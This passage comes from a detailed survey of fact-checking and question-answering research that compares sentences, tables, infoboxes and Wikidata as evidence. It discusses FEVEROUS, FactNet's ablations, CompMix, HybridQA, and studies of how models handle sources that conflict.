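| DCUF | One text and one table | 34.0% |
| HeterFC | Graph of words, plus one text | 34.8% |

The two graph models designed for FEVER did worse than using plain text, so a graph is not an advantage in itself. The links in HeterFC mattered, because its score fell when Gong and colleagues connected every word to every other word or treated all the links alike. Still, the full model scored only 1.4 points higher than plain RoBERTa.

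Plain text also came much closer to DCUF in Gong and colleagues' experiment than the baseline's verdict model did in Hu and colleagues'. This may be because Gong and colleagues trained every model on each claim twice, once with gold evidence and once with evidence from the search, as Hu and colleagues had done for DCUF. This training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant material. Much of DCUF's lead over earlier systems may have come from this training, its templates and its better search, and the second format may have added little.

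Search quality affected scores far more than the choice of verdict model. When Gong and colleagues replaced DCUF's search with the baseline's simpler one, development-set scores fell from 35.5% to 23.5% for plain RoBERTa and from 37.1% to 24.3% for HeterFC.

### Finding the right cells

Wu and colleagues' system, SEE-ST, keeps DCUF's verdict model but improves the search for evidence. It scored 44.8% on the test set, compared with DCUF's 34.0%.

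SEE-ST works with rows and columns. Wu and colleagues reason that a whole table contains too much irrelevant material to match against a claim, while a single cell contains too little. A row or column holds about as much information as a claim does. To rank a table, the system estimates how likely each row and column is to contain evidence and computes

table score = (highest row probability) × (highest column probability).

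The system then builds a graph from the retrieved sentences and the rows and columns of the best tables, which lets each affect the estimates for the others. It scores each cell by multiplying the new probabilities of its row and column, and returns the cells with the highest scores.

| System | Tables found | Sentences found | Cells found | Complete evidence set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% | 53% | 29% | 30% |
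| DCUF | 76% | 63% | 58% | 43% |
| UnifEE | 76% | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| SEE-ST | 81% | 76% | 77% | 61% |

These figures are for the development set. The baseline found sentences much more reliably than cells, while SEE-ST found both about equally well. However, a system may return 25 cells but only 5 sentences, so SEE-ST's similar results don't mean the two are equally easy to find.

The sentences seem to help the system find the cells. When Wu and colleagues removed the graph, so that the system chose cells using only the table they were in, the share of gold cells it found fell from 74% to 68%. Both figures are for a version that used three tables per claim instead of five. The graph also links tables to each other, so the sentences may not account for the whole difference.

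On the test set, SEE-ST found complete evidence for 60% of the claims and gave the right verdict on about three-quarters of those. Its label accuracy was 65%, nearly 10 points lower than on the development set. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to NEI claims, which DCUF's verdict model handles badly. These claims make up 19% of the test set but only 6% of the development set. The 44.8% score is a poor guide to what current language models could achieve, because it dates from 2023 and was obtained with RoBERTa and TAPAS.

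### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

FEVEROUS scoring relies on each claim having one correct verdict, but a claim may not have one if Wikipedia contradicts itself. Aly and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by leaving out pages that Wikipedia had flagged as needing more references. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate that other evidence in Wikipedia still contradicts 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported, or about 3,600 claims.

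One claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table on another Wikipedia page dates the creation of the title to 1492. A system that finds the 1515 date would support the claim, while one that finds the table could refute it and score zero, even though it had read its evidence correctly.

Semnani and colleagues looked for such conflicts with CLAIRE, a language-model agent they built to search Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes for anything that contradicts a given fact. People then check what it flags. In a sample of 700 facts from across Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged 44 and the researchers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. They then applied the same method to FEVEROUS. The rates found this way are minimums, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

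The higher rate in FEVEROUS is not surprising, because its claims average 25 words and often combine several facts, whereas the Wikipedia sample consisted of single facts. If each fact had a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others, a claim with two facts would have a 6.5% chance and a claim with three would have nearly a 10% chance.

The exact figure is less certain than the margin of ±0.5 points that Semnani and colleagues report. A sample of 700 claims would give a margin of about ±2.5 points at the 99% confidence level they used for Wikipedia. A margin of ±0.5 points would take about 18,000 claims, but their sample-size formula requires only 664.

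The estimate also doesn't distinguish conflicts between two sentences from conflicts between a sentence and a table. Semnani and colleagues built a separate collection of contradictions from Wikipedia, and over half of them involve numbers, often dates that differ by one year. Tables and infoboxes contain many numbers and dates, so a system that searches them as well as the text may encounter more of these conflicts than one that reads only sentences.

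## FactNet: evidence labelled by type across Wikipedia

FactNet labels infobox fields and ordinary table cells separately, while FEVEROUS gives them the same label. FactNet is also far larger. Shen and colleagues linked 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion evidence units in 316 language editions of Wikipedia, and labelled each unit as a sentence, an infobox field or a table cell. They used fixed rules instead of annotators and worked from copies of both sites dated 1 November 2025, so another group with the same copies could rebuild the dataset.

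### From a Wikidata statement to a place on the page

Besides its subject, property and value, a Wikidata statement can have qualifiers, such as the years in which it was true. To find English evidence for Einstein's date of birth, the program opens the English article on Einstein and produces three views of it. The evidence in this table is made up for illustration:

| View | Possible evidence | What the program records as its location |
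|---|---|---|
| Sentences | "He was born in Ulm on 14 March 1879." | The number of the sentence |
| Infobox | "14 March 1879", under a key for the birth date | The infobox's position on the page, and the key |
| Tables | "14 March 1879", in a timeline of Einstein's life | The number of the table, the row and the column |

The program searches only the subject's own page. A table of physicists on a separate list page would not count as evidence for Einstein's birthday, even if it had the right date. So the fact in a FactNet cell is always about the page's subject, which may make the cell more like an infobox field than like most TabFact cells.

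Within each view, the program looks for the value in one of three ways:

1. **By structure.** A prepared list matches infobox keys and table headers to Wikidata properties. If the list says that a key means "date of birth", the program converts the value to 1879-03-14 and compares it with Wikidata's.
2. **By link.** If the value is a person, place or other entity, such as Einstein's birthplace, the program follows the links on the page and accepts one that leads to Wikidata's entry for Ulm.
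3. **By text.** For a date or number in a sentence, the program reads the value and requires it to match. It does not accept near matches.

If more than one method finds the same unit, the program records the method highest on this list. As Shen and colleagues describe them, the link and text methods look for the value and do not separately test whether the sentence expresses the right relation. The program could therefore record a sentence as evidence of Einstein's birthplace even if the sentence mentions Ulm for some other reason.

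The program then stores a pointer to the evidence, which has seven parts:

(page, revision, view, location in the view, start, end, text-cleaning rules).

The start and end mark the value within the unit. In the sentence above they would be 22 and 35, because "14 March 1879" begins at character 22, counting from zero, and ends just before character 35. The revision and the text-cleaning rules are necessary because editing the page or handling spaces differently could shift those positions.

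### Shares and precision by evidence type

Shen and colleagues call evidence strong if the program found it through a link or a recognised infobox key. They also had two annotators check each of 4,200 sampled pairs of fact and evidence, and count a pair as correct only if the evidence stated the fact. Precision in this audit is the share of pairs that were correct. In a separate test, they followed a million pointers back to the source pages to see whether each pointer recovered exactly the same text.

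| | Sentence | Infobox field | Table cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all evidence | 57.5% | 28.4% | 14.1% |
| Share of strong evidence | 49.2% | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Precision, link match | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Precision, infobox-key match | 93.3% | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Precision, text match | 88.3% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| Precision, weak match | 80.8% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| Exact text recovered | 99.72% | 99.58% | 99.12% |

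Link and infobox-key matches make up 55% of FactNet's evidence. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that roughly nine in ten infobox fields are strong evidence, compared with just under half of sentences and a fifth of table cells. Keeping only the strong evidence therefore removes most of the table cells.

Overall precision was 92.1%. It depended much more on how the program found the evidence than on the evidence type. Within each kind of match, the three types differ by at most 4.5 points, while the gap between link matches and weak matches is about 15 to 18 points. Infobox fields have the highest precision in every row, but some of these differences may be noise. Shen and colleagues balanced their sample by language group and kind of match, not by evidence type, so some of the figures for table cells may rest on few examples. The audit also includes combinations that are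 hard to reconcile with the matching rules, such as sentences found through an infobox key.

The pointers almost always worked. Table cells were the least reliable, and most of their failures came from differences in spacing or invisible characters. The test checked whether a pointer led back to the same text, but not whether that text supported the fact.

### Stronger evidence, more places

Keeping only strong evidence shifts the dataset toward geographic subjects, because towns, rivers and administrative districts tend to have standard infoboxes. The share of facts about geographic subjects rises from 21.5% to 26.2%, while the share about people falls from 28.4% to 26.1% and the share about creative works falls from 6.7% to 5.2%. Among facts about people with a recorded gender, the share about men rises from 77.2% to 79.1%. The shares for Europe and North America each rise by about a percentage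 point, and those for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa fall slightly.

These shifts are modest, but they complicate comparisons between evidence types. If a model did better on FactNet's infobox fields than on its sentences, this could be partly because the fields were more often about town populations and less often about the plots of novels. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting results for strong evidence and for all evidence separately, with breakdowns by topic and region.

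### Facts that the program misses

Strict matching keeps precision high but misses some facts that the page states. Shen and colleagues had annotators examine 500 cases where Wikidata contained a fact and the page had usable text, but the program found no evidence. In 24% of these cases, the page did state the fact. Paraphrase was the main cause in 46% of these misses. In 29%, the evidence was in a part of the page that the program doesn't search by default, and in 19%, the program lacked an alternative name for an entity. For example, a sentence that calls someone the first daughter of a public figure identifies one of her parents, but the program may miss this fact if the figure's name isn't a link.

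A further audit of 300 cases found that the problem varies with the kind of fact. The page contained the missing fact in 38% of cases about dates and 34% about family relationships, compared with 19% for measurements and 16% for locations. Biographies often express dates and family relationships indirectly.

Most sentences in FactNet therefore state the value outright. The program would probably not find Einstein's date of birth in the earlier example, a sentence about his parents having their first child in March 1879. A model trained on FactNet's sentences would have fewer indirect sentences like this one in its training data than a model trained on ordinary articles. That could make learning from sentences look more like learning from infobox fields than it is.

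The program can also miss infobox evidence because its list does not match the infobox key to a Wikidata property. The list is less complete for languages with smaller Wikipedias. In Wikipedias with at least 100,000 articles, gaps in the list caused 19% of the misses and paraphrase caused 52%. In those with fewer than 10,000 articles, gaps caused 41% and paraphrase 38%. The balance between evidence types in FactNet therefore depends partly on how much work its builders have done on each language.

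### The fact-checking benchmark

Shen and colleagues used this data to build FactNet-Bench, a set of three benchmarks for completing missing facts in a database, turning questions into database queries, and fact-checking. The fact-checking benchmark has 90,000 claims in 18 languages, split almost equally between supported, refuted and NEI (not enough information). Supported and refuted claims have 1.4 gold evidence units each on average.

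A program also wrote the claims. For a supported claim, it puts the subject, property and value of a true statement into a template, which might give "The date of birth of Albert Einstein is 14 March 1879." For a refuted claim, it replaces the value with a conflicting one. For an NEI claim, it uses a value that nothing in the dataset supports or contradicts.

Because the claims all follow templates, their wording is a poor guide to the verdict. A claim-only baseline scored 38.1%, not far above the 34% from always choosing the most common label. Claim-only models had done far better on FEVER.

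The method for making refuted claims probably introduces some wrong labels. Where possible, the program takes the replacement value from a second Wikidata statement that appears to conflict with the first. Shen and colleagues checked 500 of these apparent conflicts and found that 74.2% were genuine. Another 18.6% were differences in precision, such as a full date and just the year. If the program replaced "14 March 1879" with "1879", it would label a true claim as refuted. Only 2.69% of FactNet's facts have a conflict flag, so most refuted claims presumably come from the fallback method. This method picks another value of the same kind and checks that the dataset doesn't support the resulting claim.

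The baseline systems search for evidence units, then use XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to check the claim against them. Accuracy was 65.4% when the search matched shared words and 70.1% when it used E5-large, a neural model that compares meanings.

### Removing the infoboxes and tables

Shen and colleagues then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They took out all the infobox fields and table cells and repeated the fact-checking test with sentences alone:

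| Measure | Shared-word search, all types | Shared-word search, sentences only | E5-large, all types | E5-large, sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 62.3% | 70.1% | 66.2% |
| Macro F1 | 62.1% | 58.9% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Recall@5 | 76% | 64% | 83% | 71% |
| Span F1 | 41% | 36% | 49% | 43% |

Recall@5 here requires only one gold unit among the first five. Span F1 measures how well the system marks the exact words or numbers in a unit that settle the claim. Every measure fell with every search method.

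Shen and colleagues ran the same ablation on knowledge graph completion, the task of filling in missing facts. A model receives two parts of a triple, such as a person and the property "place of birth", and ranks every entity in the benchmark as a candidate for the third. Some models use only the network of other triples. Text-aware models also read a description of each entity, assembled from its evidence units. To stop these models from copying the answer, Shen and colleagues mask any value in the description that belongs to the property in question.

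The table gives the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right entity, and the share of questions for which that entity is in the top ten:

| Model | Reads text | Average 1/r, all types | Average 1/r, sentences only | Top ten, all types | Top ten, sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | 0.198 | 0.198 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| RotatE | No | 0.241 | 0.241 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| CompGCN | No | 0.268 | 0.268 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
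| KG-S2S | Yes | 0.298 | 0.263 | 47.1% | 42.9% |
| SimKGC | Yes | 0.312 | 0.281 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| SAT | Yes | 0.362 | 0.328 | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| GLTW | Yes | 0.386 | 0.347 | 56.3% | 52.4% |

All the models that read text got worse, by several times the variation between repeated runs, while the models that don't read text were unaffected, as expected.

These models also had less evidence for each entity, an average of 9.4 units instead of 16.2. Sentences are usually longer than infobox fields, and Shen and colleagues cut each description off at 256 tokens for some models, so fewer facts would fit even if the number of units had stayed the same. The lower scores show that infoboxes and tables add useful information, but not that a fact is more useful to a model in an infobox than in a sentence.

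### Why the two fact-checking scores are hard to compare

Taking out the infoboxes and tables left some claims with no gold evidence, so Shen and colleagues relabelled them as NEI. This is consistent with their label definitions, but it means the two accuracy figures come from different tasks.

If the only gold evidence for Einstein's date of birth is an infobox field, the right verdict on the claim is "supported" when all three evidence types are available, but NEI in the sentence-only version. A system that finds no useful evidence and answers NEI both times is therefore wrong in the first case and right in the second.

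Other figures from the benchmark put rough limits on how many claims this affected. Among the supported test claims, 38.2% have at least one infobox field as gold evidence, 11.7% have at least one table cell, and 50.1% have only sentences. At most about half of the supported claims could therefore have lost all their evidence. If these claims also average 1.4 gold units, no more than 40% of them can have a second unit, so at least a tenth of the supported claims must have lost all their evidence. If refuted claims are similar, the share of NEI claims in the test rose from 33% to somewhere between 40% and 66%. A system that always answered NEI would have gained at least 7 points from the change.

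The 3.9-point drop in accuracy could therefore overstate or understate the value of infoboxes and tables. Relabelling rewards a system for failing to find evidence. It can also mark a system wrong for correctly answering "supported", if the system found another sentence that supports the claim in words the matching rules missed.

Recall@5 has a similar problem. It covers only supported and refuted claims, so the sentence-only figure excludes the relabelled claims. Some of the remaining claims also have fewer acceptable answers. If a claim had both an infobox field and a sentence as gold evidence, retrieving either one originally counted as a success, but now only the sentence counts. These changes may explain part of the fall from 83% to 71%.

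The way the program writes claims may also favour infoboxes, though this is an inference that Shen and colleagues didn't test. The template puts a property name next to a value, much as an infobox does, so "The date of birth of Albert Einstein is 14 March 1879" has nearly the same content as the field "Born: 14 March 1879". A person might instead write that Einstein was in his mid-thirties when the First World War broke out, which resembles neither the field nor the template's sentence. However, an infobox field usually leaves out the subject's name. Shen and colleagues describe indexing the text of each unit, and if they didn't add the page title, Einstein's field would be hard to distinguish in a search from that of anyone else born on the same day. The net effect is unclear.

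A cleaner version of the ablation would keep only claims that have both a sentence and an infobox field as gold evidence, and give the system one or the other. The label and the number of units would stay the same.

### Searching FactNet instead of Wikipedia

FactNet's evidence also improved results on existing datasets. Shen and colleagues built two versions of a system that retrieves 100 pieces of text and passes them to a language model, T5-base, to produce an answer. One version searches FactNet's evidence units, while the other searches ordinary Wikipedia articles cut into overlapping passages of up to 256 tokens. They tested both on FEVER and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

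| Measure | Wikipedia passages | FactNet evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, label accuracy | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| FEVER, evidence F1 | 72.3% | 76.8% |
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 67.8% | 71.2% |

The two collections differ in evidence type, since FactNet keeps infobox fields and table cells as separate units. FactNet's units are also much shorter. The gold units in its fact-checking benchmark average 210 characters, or perhaps 50 tokens in English, so the model had far less irrelevant text to read. Every FactNet unit has also matched at least one Wikidata fact, which excludes a great deal of text that would rarely answer a factual question. Units that state simple facts also suit FEVER's single-fact claims.

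Infoboxes and tables probably contributed little directly to the rise in evidence F1. FEVER's gold evidence consists only of sentences, so returning an infobox field earns no credit. A long passage, however, may include several sentences that are not gold, which would lower precision.

Selection also left FactNet with no evidence about some rare entities, and questions about them made up 27% of the errors that remained with FactNet's evidence. Shen and colleagues could have found out what the infoboxes and tables contributed by adding a third version that searched only FactNet's sentences, with the same short units and selection rule.

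### Infoboxes filled from Wikidata

Shen and colleagues acknowledge a possible circularity in FactNet. The dataset treats infoboxes as evidence for Wikidata statements, but some infoboxes get their contents from Wikidata. If an infobox takes Einstein's date of birth from Wikidata, the two dates will match even if the date is wrong.

*Analyzing Wikidata Transclusion on English Wikipedia* (2020) estimates that 62% of Wikipedia articles across all languages used Wikidata in some form in August 2020. The figure was 61% for English, 38% for Japanese and nearly 100% for Arabic and Basque. These numbers include links as well as facts, so the share of articles with an infobox filled from Wikidata must be lower. Green (2025) found that use of Wikidata on other wikis was widespread, apparently growing, and uneven from page to page.

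Shen and colleagues reply that most of FactNet's evidence consists of sentences, which people wrote. They add that every unit has a type label, so users who need independent evidence can remove the infoboxes and keep the sentences. They also see the close agreement between infoboxes and Wikidata (94.4% precision for infobox-key matches) as a sign that the matching program works.

The type labels are the best of these answers, because they let users avoid most of the problem. The point about sentences is weaker than it sounds. Sentences make up 57.5% of all the evidence but slightly less than half of the strong evidence, and Shen and colleagues themselves mention machine-translated articles in the smallest Wikipedias. FactNet also ranks infobox fields above cells and sentences when it selects the main unit from several for a fact in one language. High precision suggests that the program pairs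 fields with the right statements, but it can't show that the two sources are independent, since copying would produce the same agreement.

FactNet's design may avoid the most direct kind of copying. Its program extracts infobox values from the source of each page and doesn't fully expand templates. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, describes a Czech article whose source contains just one line for the infobox. Everything readers see in that infobox comes from Wikidata, so FactNet's program would probably find no values there to use as evidence. Any remaining circularity would come mainly from values that editors or bots copied between Wikipedia and Wikidata. If this is right, FactNet has less circular evidence than the usage figures suggest, but also less infobox evidence in languages that rely heavily on Wikidata.

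An infobox value copied from Wikidata is worthless as evidence for checking whether Wikidata is accurate, but it is still a fair test of whether a model can read an infobox, because the field contains the fact wherever the value came from. Sentence-only evidence is safer for checking Wikidata, though an editor could also have looked up a date there before writing the sentence.

### The effect of training on sentences alone

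Shen and colleagues label evidence by type partly because, they write, "models trained on sentence-only supervision may exhibit different behaviors". This remains a hypothesis, because they did not train a model on one evidence type and test it on another.

The ablation doesn't fill this gap, because its sentence-only condition gives the fact-checking system no infoboxes or tables at test time and so can't show how the system would handle them. Shen and colleagues describe removing the other evidence types from the search index and the gold evidence, but they don't say whether they also retrained the model that gives the verdict. If they didn't, that model had learned from all three types.

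FactNet tests transfer between languages by training a fact-checking system on its claims in ten widely used languages and evaluating it on claims in seven others from X-FACT, a collection drawn from professional fact-checkers. The system's average macro F1 was 0.462, compared with 0.387 for a system trained on machine translations of the same claims. The training data mixed evidence types, so this result doesn't show how well a system trained on one type would work on another.

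FactNet does contain the material for such an experiment. Researchers could select facts that appear as a sentence, an infobox field and a table cell on the same page, and write one set of claims about them. They could then train three models, each on a single evidence type, and test every model on all three types. Because the claims, topics and labels would stay the same, the nine scores would show how much each model's performance dropped on unfamiliar evidence types. FactNet has fewer than two evidence units per statement on average, so facts with all three forms must be a minority, but even a small fraction of its 1.7 billion statements would be enough. Most of the sentences would still state the value outright, so the experiment would also need a set of paraphrased sentences to test the models on ordinary prose.

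## CompMix: one question set, four kinds of source

Researchers have already run an experiment much like the one FactNet would allow, but with questions instead of claims. *CompMix* (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2023) presents 9,410 questions about books, films, music, television series and soccer. A system can look for answers in Wikidata or in Wikipedia's sentences, tables or infoboxes. A researcher can therefore give the system only sentences, then only infoboxes, and compare its scores on the same questions.

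FEVER and TabFact differ in their claims and labels as well as their evidence. Using a fixed set of questions removes the first two differences, but sources can still differ in whether they contain the answer, and this matters a great deal.

### From conversations to questions

The questions come from ConvMix, an earlier collection of 3,000 conversations by the same researchers. Each worker chose a subject, asked a question about it, found the answer in Wikidata or Wikipedia, and then asked follow-up questions. In one conversation, the worker asked who wrote *Slaughterhouse-Five* and went on to ask, "Which war is discussed in the book?" A search for the second question alone would fail, so workers also wrote a complete version of each follow-up. CompMix consists of these complete questions.

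Workers could use any source, and 2,626 of the conversations drew on more than one. Earlier researchers often took questions written for a database, deleted up to half of the database, and showed that adding text improved the results. Christmann and colleagues object that other sources are bound to help once researchers deliberately weaken the main one.

### Which sources contain the answers

Christmann and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. They recorded which source each worker had used, and they used a program to collect as much evidence as it could from each source and check whether the right answer appeared in that evidence.

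| Source | Workers found the answer here | Program found the answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 30.8% | 80.7% |
| Sentences | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infoboxes | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| Tables | 11.2% | 27.2% |
| Sentences and infoboxes | 58.0% | 73.4% |
| Sentences, infoboxes and tables | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| All four | 100% | 86.5% |

Tables rank last on both measures. Adding them to the other three sources raises the program's coverage by only 0.4 points, so nearly every answer in a table also appears in another source.

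The program's figures are probably too high, because an answer can appear in evidence that has nothing to do with the question. For example, Brazil was the runner-up in the 1998 World Cup, and "Brazil" must appear in many sentences about that tournament. The workers' records, by contrast, undercount sources. They list only text as the source for the year Matt Groening was born, although Wikidata and his infobox almost certainly have it too.

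By the program's count, all four sources contain the answer to about 20% of the questions, or roughly 1,900. Those questions would give the fairest comparison between evidence types, because missing answers wouldn't lower any source's score.

### Turning four kinds of source into text

The ConvMix system, called CONVINSE, breaks the sources into Wikidata facts, sentences, table rows and infobox entries, and writes each as a line of text. These are examples for *Game of Thrones*, with the table row shortened:

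| Unit | Text that the system searches |
|---|---|
| Wikidata fact | Game of Thrones, cast member, Nikolaj Coster-Waldau, character role, Jaime Lannister |
| Sentence | Game of Thrones, The third and youngest Lannister sibling is the dwarf Tyrion |
| Table row | Game of Thrones, Season is Season 1, First aired is April 17, 2011 |
| Infobox entry | Game of Thrones, Running time, 50-82 minutes |

An infobox entry with the page title at the front looks almost exactly like a Wikidata fact. CONVINSE ranks all the lines together by the words they share with the question and keeps the top 100. A language model then generates an answer from these.

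Matching words works badly when the question and the evidence use different ones. Min, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *UniHGKR*, trained a neural retriever for all four kinds of unit instead. They built a pool of 10.2 million units for CompMix, of which 58% are text, 22% Wikidata facts, and about 10% each table rows and infobox entries, so the last two are scarcer than in FactNet. GPT-4o-mini rewrote structured units as ordinary sentences. The retriever then learned to represent a unit d and its sentence t by similar vectors, by minimising

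−log( exp(f(d, t)/τ) / [exp(f(d, t)/τ) + Σ exp(f(d, b)/τ)] ),

where f measures similarity, the sum runs over texts b with other meanings, and τ controls how sharply the model separates them. The loss is small when d is much closer to its own sentence than to the others. This pushes the retriever to represent the fact and ignore its form. Systems using this retriever improved on the best earlier ConvMix results by up to 5.9 points.

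### Accuracy by source

Christmann and colleagues trained CONVINSE's answering model on evidence from all four sources, then tested it with each source alone. The last column below divides the second figure by the first to estimate how often the model answered correctly when the evidence contained the answer.

| Source | Answer among the 100 lines | Correct answers | Correct when the answer was there |
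|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 47.5% | 25.1% | 53% |
| Sentences | 35.2% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Infoboxes | 36.9% | 25.8% | 70% |
| Tables | 11.7% | 6.2% | 53% |
| All four | 54.2% | 34.2% | 63% |

With tables alone, the system answered only 6.2% of the questions, about a quarter of its score with infoboxes. Most of the gap comes from missing answers, since the answer was among the 100 lines for only 11.7% of the questions. Christmann and colleagues suggest that the awkward wording of the table rows may be to blame, but when the answer was there, the model did about as well with tables as with Wikidata.

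The last column still reflects more than how well the model reads. Each source answers different questions, and infoboxes may suit the easy ones, such as a film's running time. The model was also more accurate when more lines contained the answer, scoring 43% with one line and 76% with four. Repetition may help the model choose, but widely repeated facts are also likely to be well known.

*SPAGHETTI* (Zhang, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on CompMix with GPT-3.5. The system scored 53.8% with text alone, 48.9% with tables and infoboxes, and 58.5% with all sources, so the gap between text and semi-structured evidence was only about 5 points. These scores count only exact matches with the recorded answer. Wikidata alone scored 32.9%, but under a different matching rule.

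GPT-3.5 also answered many of the questions correctly without any source. It scored 68.0% when GPT-4 judged whether answers had the right meaning, compared with 65.9% for the system using tables and infoboxes and 71.1% for the system using text. A high score with one source may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model used that source.

Exact matching also understates these systems' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 answers from the GPT-4 version by hand and judged 92 correct, while exact matching accepted 60. Many of the rejected answers were worded differently from the recorded ones, and in a few cases the recorded answer was wrong.

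### Question sets that favour one source

Fixing the questions doesn't make a comparison neutral if their authors had one source in mind. Oğuz, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UniK-QA*, tested one design on four question sets. NaturalQuestions comes from Google searches, with answers marked in Wikipedia. WebQuestions was built around Freebase, a database similar to Wikidata. The other two are TriviaQA and CuratedTREC, a set intended for text. The scores are the share of answers that matched exactly:

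| Evidence | NaturalQuestions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.0% | 50.6% | 64.0% | 54.3% |
| Tables | 36.0% | 41.0% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Database | 27.9% | 55.6% | 35.4% | 32.4% |
| Text and tables | 54.1% | 50.2% | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| All three | 54.0% | 57.8% | 64.1% | 55.3% |

Results are much better with text than with the database on three sets, but the database gives better results on WebQuestions, which was written for it. On NaturalQuestions, the language model scored 28.5% with no evidence and did no better with the database alone.

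Adding tables helped most on NaturalQuestions, where the score rose by 5.1 points, and made almost no difference on WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. Part of the NaturalQuestions gain may come from lists, which Oğuz and colleagues added at the same time. They also took their tables from the NaturalQuestions release, so that dataset was the most likely to benefit.

In one check, they took the model trained on both text and tables and tested it with only text from NaturalQuestions' search results. It scored 48.7%, almost the same as the 49.0% for the model trained on text alone. Training on tables as well had little effect on how well the model used text, which suggests that the 5.1-point gain came from the extra information. Shen and colleagues' remark about FactNet concerns the reverse case, in which a model trained only on sentences is given a table.

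How they wrote out the tables also mattered. For questions with answers in tables, joining the cells of each row with commas put an answer among the first 20 results 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for templates like those in TabFact. In the TabFact experiments, however, templates had worked far better than bare cells. One possible reason for the difference is that Oğuz and colleagues cut tables into pieces of 100 tokens, so the extra words in a template leave less room for data. They also repeated the header row in every piece, which preserved the context that bare cells lack.

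### Questions that need several sources at once

One source is often enough to answer a CompMix question, but the 69,611 questions in *HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) need both a table and text. Workers wrote each question from a Wikipedia table and passages from the pages it links to. One table lists Myanmar's flag bearers at the Olympics, and the linked pages describe the athletes, so answering a question can require finding a person in the table and their birth date in the text.

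A table-only system answered 8.3% of the test questions correctly, and a passage-only system 19.1%. HYBRIDER, which used both, reached 43.8%, while people scored 88.2%. Because the questions are meant to be unanswerable from either source alone, the low single-source scores mainly confirm that the workers followed their instructions. We can't tell from them whether tables or passages are harder to read.

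HYBRIDER was right 56.2% of the time when the answer was in a cell and 37.5% when it was in a passage. The system finds cells related to the question, picks the best one, and either stays there or moves to another cell in the same row. If the final cell has no link, its contents are the answer. Otherwise the system must also find the answer in the linked passage. That last step succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for each of the earlier ones. A table is harder to navigate than a sentence, but a system that reaches the right cell doesn't have to pick the answer out of surrounding text.

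More recent retrieval methods still have trouble with questions that combine sources. *HETERQA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 857 questions about businesses on the review site Yelp. Each combines fields from a table with one or two constraints from reviews, photos, locations or a graph of features that customers mention. For example, a user might want a nearby, highly rated restaurant that looks like another one.

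The best method combined word matching with a neural retriever, then reranked the results. It found 32.8% of the correct businesses in its first ten results. With reranking, word matching alone found 27.2% and the neural retriever alone found 24.3%. Combining the two helped most when the question involved reviews, and usually much less when the question combined location with the feature graph. An agent that searched repeatedly found 25.8% and took 108 seconds per question instead of about 6.

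These scores can't rank the source types, because every question mixes them. The retrievers also read the table fields as text, although a database query could check many of them exactly. Language models also did poorly at selecting the correct businesses from the top 30, with a best macro F1 of about 16%.

### When the sources disagree

Using several sources can also make it harder to choose the right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-checked sample, the GPT-4 system made five genuine errors. In four of them, it had retrieved the right answer but chose another because of conflicting or misleading evidence.

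Contradictions within Wikipedia already cause problems in FEVEROUS, and differences between Wikipedia and Wikidata cause more. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares answers from Wikipedia tables with answers to the same questions from Wikidata. Dakar's elevation is 22 metres in a table and 10 metres in Wikidata, perhaps because the figures refer to different points in the city. Many other mismatches aren't contradictions. For the release of *Chariots of Fire*, the table gives 1981, while Wikidata gives six dates for different countries. For the season finale of *Designated Survivor*, one source gives the second season's finale and the other gives the third's. A system that treated every mismatch as a conflict would reject correct evidence.

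*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow text or numbers when the two point to opposite answers. A program generated a series of 16 risk readings between 0 and 1, one per minute, and the model had to predict whether the next would be above 0.5. The model also received a written summary that described the level and trend but contained no readings. To create a conflict, the researchers based the summary on a second series with the opposite outcome.

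They tested seven open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Every model was very accurate when given only the correct source. When the sources conflicted, all four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers. Llama 3 and Mistral relied more on the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma 2 was the most balanced.

In this basic test, both sources cover the same period and nothing marks either as more reliable, so the results measure a preference rather than a mistake. In other versions, one source was the more sensible choice. Models usually followed the more recent source when the two covered different periods, but they were less consistent at discounting a visibly damaged source, such as a series with half its readings missing. Many models, especially Qwen3 and Gemma, also followed a wrong forecast from an outside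 tool over the evidence.

The order of the sources affected the results throughout. Models generally gave more weight to the last source, and text gained much more from coming last than numbers did. However, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence. Both results may be correct because the tasks were different, but any comparison of evidence types should present them in both orders.

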